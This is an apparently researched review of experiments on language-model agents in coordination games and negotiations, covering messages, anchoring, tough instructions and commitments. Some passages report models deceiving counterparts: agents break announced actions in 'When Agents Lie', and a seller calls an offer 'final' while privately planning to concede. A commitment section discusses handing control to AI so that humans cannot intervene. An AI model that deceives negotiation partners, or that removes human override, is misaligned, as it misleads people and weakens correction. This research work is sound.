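Lorè and colleagues had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of a game, with or without exchanging one short sentence before each choice. They tested four small models in four games and under six cover stories, for a total of 19,200 pairs. Their main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Across all the games, this fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them.

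To tell whether messages prevented clashes, we need to know which pairs of actions the agents ended up with, not just how steady their play was. Two agents that refuse in every round never change their action, yet they earn nothing. They could avoid every clash by taking turns refusing, even though each would then change its action every round.

| Snowdrift | Both yield | One yields | Both refuse |
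|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48.3% | 26.6% | 25.2% |
| Messages | 75.3% | 18.3% | 6.4% |

Messages did reduce clashes here, by about three quarters. Average earnings rose from 2.25 to 2.81 points per agent per round. The rise came entirely from fewer rounds in which both agents refused to yield, because a pair earns 6 points in total whether one agent yields or both do.

Because only mutual refusals reduce a pair's total, we can work out each model's clash rate from its average earnings:

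| Model | Both refuse, no messages | Both refuse, messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% | 2.8% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 38.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Qwen and Granite account for 93% of the overall drop, and their silent play was odd. In 97% of Qwen's silent Snowdrift games and 88% of Granite's, both agents changed their action at every opportunity. In most of these games they switched together, both yielding in one round and both refusing in the next.

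Qwen also changed its action 99.8% of the time in a game called Harmony, where one action is best whatever the other player does, so this doesn't look like a dispute over who should yield. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last letter the model wrote would fit the pattern, though they didn't test this. In Gemma and Falcon, which had no such habit, messages reduced clashes by only two or three percentage points. Those results are probably a better guide to how talk affects agents that already play sensibly.

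Under the instructions, agents also weren't supposed to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages, so they couldn't use talk to settle who would yield, as players do in Farrell's model. A message like "I'll yield this time if you yield next time" was against the rules. Exactly one agent yielded in a smaller share of rounds, and the agents avoided clashes by both yielding. Mutual yielding involves no loss in this version of Snowdrift, but in the 40/60 demand game it would mean that both players demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

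Some of the steadying effect didn't depend on what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues took games that agents had already played, replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue," and measured how likely the model was to change its action. For Qwen, the real message lowered this likelihood by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and the unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the two lowered it by about the same amount. But when the unrelated sentences appeared as a message from the partner, all four models became more likely to change their action, perhaps because a partner who sends irrelevant messages seems harder to predict.

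### One word in the Stag Hunt

Talking makes coordination much easier when everyone prefers the same outcome. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a three-round Stag Hunt. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. In some groups, every model could broadcast a single word before choosing.

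When the four models came from different developers, nobody hunted stag without the word. With it, Madmoun and Lahlou report cooperation of 48.3%.

The true figure may be about twice the reported 48.3%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the main results report cooperation of 52.2% without talk and 50.0% with it. But the more detailed analysis gives 100% with talk, and every agent in those groups earned exactly 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all four hunted stag every round. If the same mistake affected the 48.3% for the mixed groups, nearly every agent in them hunted stag once they could talk.

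Hunting stag is worthwhile for an agent only if it thinks the other three are more than 30% likely to all hunt stag too. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to do so. Agents that couldn't send messages apparently thought the others were less likely than that to hunt stag.

A one-word message was enough to change this because nobody had a reason to lie. Aumann's objection doesn't apply here, since a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do. The plainest message, "stag", was the most useful and made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together", which don't name an action, worked less well.

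Madmoun and Lahlou found an even larger effect with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a game where four players contribute tokens to a shared pot. When the agents could talk, cooperation rose from 0% to 100% and average earnings rose from 192 to 480 tokens. The game multiplied the pot by four and split it equally among the four players, so a player who contributed a token got one back. To cooperate, the agents only had to notice that they could help the others without losing any tokens themselves.

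### When both want to coordinate on different outcomes

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in the Battle of the Sexes. If both players chose the same option, one earned 10 and the other 7. Otherwise, both earned nothing. The agents played in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, and each was instructed to be either cooperative or selfish. In half the experiments, each agent sent a message before every choice.

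Talk mostly didn't help, and in the ten-round games it seems to have made matching harder. Without messages, GPT-4o agents mismatched almost every time at first, but they learned from earlier rounds and became moderately good at matching. With messages, they improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama agents got a little better over time without messages and a little worse with them.

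The effect of messages also varied with the language. Llama earned at least as much with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often slightly less with them in English and Arabic, especially when the game lasted only one round. Each of these comparisons is weak evidence on its own, because Buscemi and colleagues ran each setup only ten times and the margins of error were wide.

People in the 1989 experiment at least gained a little from two-way messages, although their messages could only name an action. The language models wrote several sentences per message, and GPT-4o's English messages averaged about 500 characters in the repeated games.

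One possible reason for the poor result is politeness. Two agents will mismatch if each defers to the other's favourite, just as they will if each insists on its own. Buscemi and colleagues counted common words and measured message length, which isn't enough to show whether this happened. The agents were at least courteous, since words such as "preference" and "appreciate" were among the most frequent in English.

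In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn known AI risks into 1,535 realistic dilemmas, each with the structure of a standard game. In the 141 versions of the Battle of the Sexes, 15 models playing against copies of themselves without communicating chose the same option as their copies 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

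Cobben and colleagues also had different models play each other without exchanging messages. Across all the games, these mixed pairs reached the best joint outcome about 6 percentage points less often than pairs of copies. This bears on why mixed pairs that could talk clashed less than copies did in Yao and colleagues' results. If being different were enough to avoid clashes, mixed pairs should have done better without messages too. However, the two studies used different games, and the 6-point gap covers many games that didn't involve dividing anything.

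### Promises to swerve

The collection has 379 Chicken scenarios, more than for any other dilemma except the prisoner's dilemma. In these, two parties confront each other and each can back down or press on. Models usually chose the safer option. In the six models that Cobben and colleagues used to test possible remedies, both sides pressed on, the equivalent of a crash, only 6% of the time.

The researchers tested communication by adding text to the prompt that described an exchange of non-binding messages, or a binding contract, and then asking the model to choose. The agents did not write to each other.

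| Text added to the prompt | Mutual crashes in Chicken |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Non-binding messages | 26% |
| Binding contract | 38% |

Language models that read that the other side would swerve often went straight. This was a sensible reply for each model, because a player does best by going straight while the other swerves. But both sides had read similar assurances, so both went straight. The level-k model predicts the same failure for two trusting players in the 40/60 game.

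The contract did more damage than the messages. It was only a description, and each model remained free to choose, whereas a contract that really stopped both sides from going straight would have made a crash impossible. If a model thinks the other side must keep its promise but that it can break its own, it has even more reason to go straight than if it had only received a message.

These were one-shot games, and the models didn't write the promises they read. An agent that had just written "I will back down" might be more likely to do it. The result shows how models respond to an assurance, but a live conversation could turn out differently.

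Averaged over all the types of game, every remedy helped at least a little. Without a remedy, the six models chose the best joint outcome 62% of the time. Contracts added 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator that privately told each side what to do added 31. In Chicken, two identical promises can't give the sides different roles, but a mediator can, by telling one to swerve and the other to go straight.

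### Bargaining by offers

When agents can make and accept offers, they rarely end up with nothing. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The seller could make goods for 30 each, and the buyer could resell them for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high (80 units on average) or low (40). The two took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and could attach a written message to each offer. If they hadn't agreed after ten rounds, both earned zero.

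The table covers 2,160 of these negotiations, in which copies of the same model bargained with free text. Liang and Xu grouped nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into three levels of ability.

| | Baseline | Mid-tier | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 |
| Share of the possible profit captured, ignoring delay | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
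| Agreed to a contract that lost money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

An agreement rate this high can be misleading. Almost one in five negotiations between baseline models ended in a contract that left one side worse off than no deal, even though agents were instructed to reject such offers. A weak agent in these negotiations can fail by accepting a bad offer as well as by not reaching agreement, whereas a player in a Nash demand game gets less than they asked for only if the demands clash.

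Disagreement hurt the agents mainly by delaying their deals. In the theoretical benchmark, fully rational players settle after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took about three. If both sides discount a deal's value by 10% for each further round, a contract signed in the third round is worth 81% of the same contract signed in the first. With that discount, the models kept about 75% of the possible profit, compared with 97.5% for the benchmark. Flagship models took the longest but reached the best contracts, so they probably used some of the extra rounds to find better terms rather than to fight over shares.

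Liang and Xu ran another 2,160 negotiations in which agents could exchange only numbers. Removing text changed how buyers and sellers split the profit, but the direction depended on the model. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% with text to 51.3% without it. With Google's mid-tier and flagship models, sellers gained instead.

So GPT-5-mini's written messages had been helping its sellers, while Gemini's had been helping its buyers. It isn't obvious why. Buyers and sellers used the same model and had prompts with the same structure, so the cause must be some difference in how each family argues for the two roles.

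Other choices had larger effects on the split than text did:

- **Stated patience.** The prompts told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain.
- **Developer.** With copies bargaining against each other, buyers took an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The same order held when agents could send only numbers.
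- **Opponent.** Google's flagship took 67% as a buyer against other developers' flagships and kept 48% as a seller, but Qwen's flagship kept only 27% as a seller.

The split varied much less with a model's ability than with its developer. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%.

Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings without a person approving the individual steps. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones than weaker agents did. The trial shows that agents can close deals for real goods in words, but it had no group that bargained in numbers alone, so it can't show what the words contributed.

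### What a believed message makes the listener do

The results differ so much between games because the best reply to the same kind of message differs too. The last column shows what happens if both players send a friendly message, believe the one they receive, and choose the reply that gives them the highest payoff.

| Game | Friendly message | Best reply if believed | If both send it and both reply this way |
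|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Hunt stag | Both get the best outcome |
| Battle of the Sexes | "I will choose your favourite" | Choose your own favourite | They mismatch |
| Chicken or Snowdrift | "I will yield" | Refuse | They clash |
| Nash demand game | "I will ask for 40" | Ask for 60 | They clash |
| Nash demand game | "I will ask for 50" | Ask for 50 | They divide everything |

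In the Stag Hunt, trust leads the listener to do what the speaker wants. In the games about who gives way, trust gives the listener a reason to take more, and two trusting players do worse than two cautious ones. In the Nash demand game, the effect of trust depends on how much the speaker offers to take. If the offer is less than half, a trusting listener has a reason to take the rest, but if it is exactly half, the listener can do no better than take the other half.

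Messages reduced clashes in Snowdrift, which seems to contradict this. But the agents there weren't supposed to say what they would do, so there was no promise to take advantage of. They also played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, so an agent that exploited its partner could expect to suffer for it later. The models in the Chicken scenarios had an explicit assurance and only one choice to make.

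The effect of messages depends as much on how agents play without them as on the type of game. Messages helped most where agents did badly without them, as with the stag-hunt agents that never cooperated, the Qwen agents that all refused at once, and the agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment, which clashed in most rounds. In Chicken, models without messages crashed only 6% of the time, so messages could increase crashes far more than they could reduce them.

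Judging by their averages, the models in Affonso's demand game also played cautiously without messages. Talking could help them claim the tokens they left if it led both to ask for half, but it could make their demands incompatible if each offered to take less and the other believed it and asked for more.

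## Anchors, rigid positions and commitments in language-model bargaining

Human bargaining can break down when someone opens with an extreme number, refuses to move, or deliberately makes it harder for themselves to back down. Researchers have tested how language models respond to high opening prices and how they bargain when instructed to be tough. They have much less evidence on models that announce a position and are then held to it.

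### High opening prices

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist listings. Each agent was given only its own target price. The pairs bargained over each item twice, giving 322 simulations per model in each condition. In some conditions the seller was told to open above its target, and in one of these the buyer was told about the tactic.

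The table converts the published scores into average prices, where 0 is the buyer's target and 100 is the seller's.

| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69 | 97 | 83 |

Opening high raised the price for every model, and warning the buyer undid only part of the increase.

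Takenami and colleagues then replaced the GPT-4o buyer with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases in which the seller opened at the same price and the buyer had been warned about the tactic. But o1 was a tougher buyer in general. It paid about 18 points less than GPT-4o when sellers had no instruction, and about 25 points less when the buyer was warned. Without a warning, a high opening raised the price about as much for o1 as for GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, is a better example of resistance to the tactic. Without a warning, a high opening raised the price it paid by 18 points, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. With a warning, a high opening did not raise QwQ's price.

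Takenami and colleagues measured prices and satisfaction but not how often talks failed, and their design made failure unlikely. They set the buyer's limit at 70 on this scale for scoring, but didn't tell the agents about it. The average price after a high opening was above that limit for all four models.

GPT-4o buyers also reported more satisfaction in 32 of 50 cases where a high opening had made them pay more. High openings tend to anger human buyers, which seems to be one reason such openings lead to impasse. If models don't react this way, a high opening might raise the price without ending the talks. However, a model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how it would act.

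### Speaking first

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) presents AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for testing bargaining models. In one test, three Gemini models tried to buy a camera. The table gives the average price each paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
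| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

Opening $30 higher raised the final price by $5 to $15. Making the first offer helped two of the buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it went first.

This test also reports only prices. In AgoraBench's main results for the same kind of market, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to reach a deal 28% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 38% of the time, so openings could have had a large effect on the failure rate. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which aggressive openings were associated with better terms but fewer agreements.

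Comparing average deal prices can also mislead when different negotiations succeed under each condition. According to *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), model buyers opened at almost the same price in English and Korean, but sellers conceded much more in Korean and the two sides ended closer together. Completed deals were far cheaper in Korean, but the language also affected which negotiations succeeded, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

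An opening offer can also predict the final terms without anchoring anyone. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the correlation between the opening and final payments was 0.86 when buyers made the first offer and 0.38 when sellers did, probably because only buyers knew the level of demand.

### Conceding with and without words

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether free text makes bargainers more or less flexible. A buyer who could pay up to $235,000 negotiated for a house with a seller who could accept no less than $225,000. Some pairs wrote freely and others exchanged only numbers. Each of four small OpenAI models bargained with itself, and the study compared the models with people from an earlier experiment.

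They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn, a is the pace of concessions, b is half the total movement, c sets the timing and d is the central price. They used the curve to define two measures:

- **Burstiness** is |a| × b, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1. It measures how fast the bargainer concedes at the peak.
- **The Concession-Rigidity Index** is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns. It measures the share of the negotiation outside the main burst of concessions.

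A rigidity score near 0 means a negotiator made steady concessions throughout. Human buyers who could write messages scored 0.64 in negotiations averaging 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns.

Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns in which a bargainer refuses to concede or repeats an offer, which doesn't quite match the formula. A bargainer who never concedes would score 1 by this description, but the formula would have no burst of concessions to measure.

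| Rigidity | Buyer, free text | Buyer, numbers only | Seller, free text | Seller, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Free text made people slightly more rigid but barely affected the models' rigidity. Burstiness also changed little. Model buyers were much less rigid than human buyers in both formats.

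A low rigidity score doesn't mean that a buyer gave in easily, because a buyer who gets the opening price has nothing to concede. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had almost no rigidity, yet their median price was $225,000, the least the seller could accept. People settled at $230,000, the midpoint. Model buyers typically anchored at $225,000, and sellers in three of the four models often revealed their minimum early.

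The estimates are also fragile, because a four-parameter curve can fit five or six turns of offers in many ways. Shah and colleagues compared prices and concessions, not failure rates, so their results don't show whether free text prevents impasse.

AgoraBench has clearer evidence that inflexible offers can end talks. Oh and colleagues had some buyers raise their offers on a fixed schedule, from 50% to 100% of their budget, whatever the seller did. Six models using this schedule to buy a single product from a DeepSeek seller reached a deal 36% of the time on average, compared with 96% when they chose their own offers. The offers would eventually have reached the full budget, but the seller often left first. Deal rates with the schedule ranged from 5% to 77% across models, so the wording that accompanied the offers may have mattered too.

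### Orders to bargain hard

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, ran a game close to the Nash demand game. Two agents, both using Google's small Gemma 3 12B model, divided the width of a road between self-driving cars and human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, one agent and then the other made a public claim with a message. They had a deal as soon as their two claims fitted within the road's width, and any unclaimed road went to nobody. If they never agreed, a rule divided the road in proportion to traffic. Each extra round cut the value of the result by 10%.

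Aggressive agents had instructions to get as much of the road as possible, and fair agents to find a division that was fair to both. With information about traffic safety in their prompts, the pairs reached agreement at these rates:

| Instructions | Reached agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 55% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 84% |
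| Both fair | 99% |

The agent that spoke second could always see which claim would fit, so these failures didn't come from having to guess. When both types of traffic were equally dense, failure gave each agent half the road after four rounds of delay, worth 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 33% of the road. Accepting 40% in the first round would have been better. Yet aggressive agents reached a deal in only one of 15 negotiations (7%) when traffic was equal, compared with 35% when it was unequal. As in the 40/60 game, the agents' positions were equal, so there was no obvious way to decide which should give way.

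Fair agents, by contrast, sometimes left part of the road unused. Only 73% of their negotiations ended with nearly all of it in use. When aggressive agents agreed, their claims covered 96% of the road on average.

Every pair could talk, so the experiment measures the effect of instructions, not of messages. The instructions were also private, so an order to be aggressive could stop an agent from yielding without giving its opponent a reason to yield, as with the hidden bet in Schelling's house example.

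*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) used more exact instructions. Model agents played trucking companies negotiating with a broker that followed a formula. "Hardliners" opened at 90% of the price range, made tiny early concessions, and were told to walk away at round eight if the broker hadn't moved far enough. "Anchoring" agents opened at 95% and could concede at most 2% per round.

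The last column below counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Instructed style | Reached a deal | Trucker's share of the price range in deals | Average share including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 99.7% | 14% | 14% |
| Tit-for-tat | 91.7% | 24% | 22% |
| Waits for the deadline | 71.6% | 41% | 29% |
| Anchoring | 63.0% | 44% | 28% |
| Hardliner | 52.9% | 34% | 18% |

Tough openings could benefit the agent that made them, even though they lost over a third of the possible deals. Hardline agents earned less than agents that matched the broker's concessions.

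The models also conceded more than their instructions suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues turned the same styles into fixed rules, hardliners closed only 4% of deals and anchoring agents 24%. The rule-based hardliner walked away unless the broker had reached 60% of the price range by round eight, but the broker's target was normally 50%, so the two positions were almost always incompatible. The model hardliners made deals by settling for less. An opponent who knows that a model tends to settle has little reason to take its tough position seriously.

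Instructions to bargain aggressively had little effect in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded for 69 employees. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). They got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. However, an agent in this market could try someone else when talks failed, which a player in a demand game can't do. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed from the others in other ways.

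None of these experiments varied whether an audience or a principal could see the agent back down, so they can't show whether models, like people, compromise less when they have to answer to someone.

### Announced positions

A model may also harden its position without being told to. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes negotiations limited to six messages, in which a proposal in the fifth message left the other agent only a final reply. With full information, 17 of 30 pairs of identical models reached such a proposal, and in 13 of these the proposer asked for more than in its previous proposal. With coarse information, there were five such proposals, two of which raised the demand. These counts don't show how often the higher demand prevented a deal.

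In one conversation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller offered to come down to 34 as a "final reasonable middle ground", although its private note was to "leave room for final". It later rejected a price of 26 that would have earned it 3.6, and neither side got anything. The buyer could infer little from the word "final" about what the seller would do next.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured how often models keep to positions they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose one, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. When all five used the same model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%.

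Whether Claude Opus 4.6 kept its announcements depended heavily on the game. It never broke one in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. It broke 62% of them in a game where at least one agent had to give up some reward or everyone lost, which is closer to a dispute over who should give way. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

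In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% of its games, Gemini in 71% and Claude in 85%. But these counts don't show that commitment made deadlock more likely. The contracts in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios don't show it either, because they described the other side as legally bound to back down, not to press on.

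### The case for and against credible commitment

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". A commitment is credible if others believe the agent will carry it out. Credible commitments can allow agents to cooperate even if they don't trust each other. For example, an AI system might commit to erasing private information, which people can't reliably do. Two bargainers might then be willing to reveal their limits to it.

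The same ability makes threats more believable. Ransomware works better if victims trust the attacker to restore their data after payment. Credible threats can also encourage brinkmanship, in which each side moves closer to mutual disaster, expecting the other to back down. If both sides can commit, each may rush to commit first, and their commitments can clash like the crossed letters in Schelling's example.

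Hammond and colleagues add that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. Bargainers would then have a reason to hand control to an AI agent, which would make mistakes harder to correct. Their examples include a Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. In another example, from 2003, the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

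These examples support the worry about rigid systems, but they aren't data on bargaining between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that agents with commitment powers are not yet widespread. Nobody has measured how often such agents would make incompatible commitments, or how often their opponents would believe them. In the Jena experiment, people mostly learned to commit to about half, which is a reason not to assume the worst. But there may be no practice rounds in a military crisis, and a single clash could do far more harm.

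Hammond and colleagues suggest research on agents that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change. Renegotiation would make mistakes less dangerous, but the other side has less reason to yield to a commitment that is easy to renegotiate.

### How a model's own words could bind it

A language model might stick to what it has said even if there is no penalty for breaking its word. The model writes each message by continuing the text it has been given, which usually includes its instructions and its own earlier messages. If that text contains "I will take 60 and no less", a demand of 60 is a more natural continuation than a demand of 50. The payoffs haven't changed, so the statement is still cheap talk, but the model may behave as if it were committed.

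Instructions could have a similar effect. A model instructed never to accept less than 60 is like Schelling's company agent who has no power to offer more, but the model can still accept 50.

Some evidence for self-binding comes from outside bargaining. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to keep its earlier answer to a question when that answer was visible. The effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to a different model. In that condition, the model changed its answer 33% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31% with it hidden.

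Language models often contradict themselves when they bargain. One GPT-4o-mini buyer in AgoraBench offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their broker's formula with a language model, the broker lowered an earlier offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the wood agent abandoned a division it had just proposed.

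Self-binding could also be mistaken for anchoring. In one of Takenami and colleagues' examples, a seller settled for $2,150 after opening at $2,550 for an apartment, and for $2,450 after opening at $2,750. The higher opening may have raised what the buyer was willing to pay, but the seller also conceded $100 less, perhaps because it was sticking to its own opening.

An experimenter could separate the two by giving a model the same demand game each time and changing only the source of a number. The demands in this table are invented.

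| Text the model sees before it chooses | Average demand |
|---|---|
| No number | 50 |
| An agent in an unrelated game demanded 60 | 53 |
| The model itself proposed 60 earlier | 55 |
| The model itself said it would take 60 and no less | 59 |

Anchoring would account for the first 3 points, attachment to the model's own proposal for another 2, and the promise to hold firm for another 4. The number in the second row has to come from an unrelated game, because an opponent's claim to 60 would reveal that only 40 is left.

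The experimenter would also have to write the earlier statement into the model's record, because a model that chose to say 60 might have demanded 60 anyway. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* for a related reason, to separate a model's skill at communicating from its willingness to break its word.

Finally, the model should be told that its statement never reached the opponent. Otherwise it might hold out for 60 because it predicts that the opponent will give way, which would be strategy rather than self-binding. The same design would work for instructions, with the order to accept no less than 60 addressed either to the model or to an unrelated agent.

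Even anchoring, the weaker effect, could cause a clash in a one-shot demand game, since two demands of 53 total 106 and only 100 points are available. If the agents could revise their demands, two anchored agents would need to give up only 3 points each, but two agents that treated their earlier statements as commitments might never make that concession.
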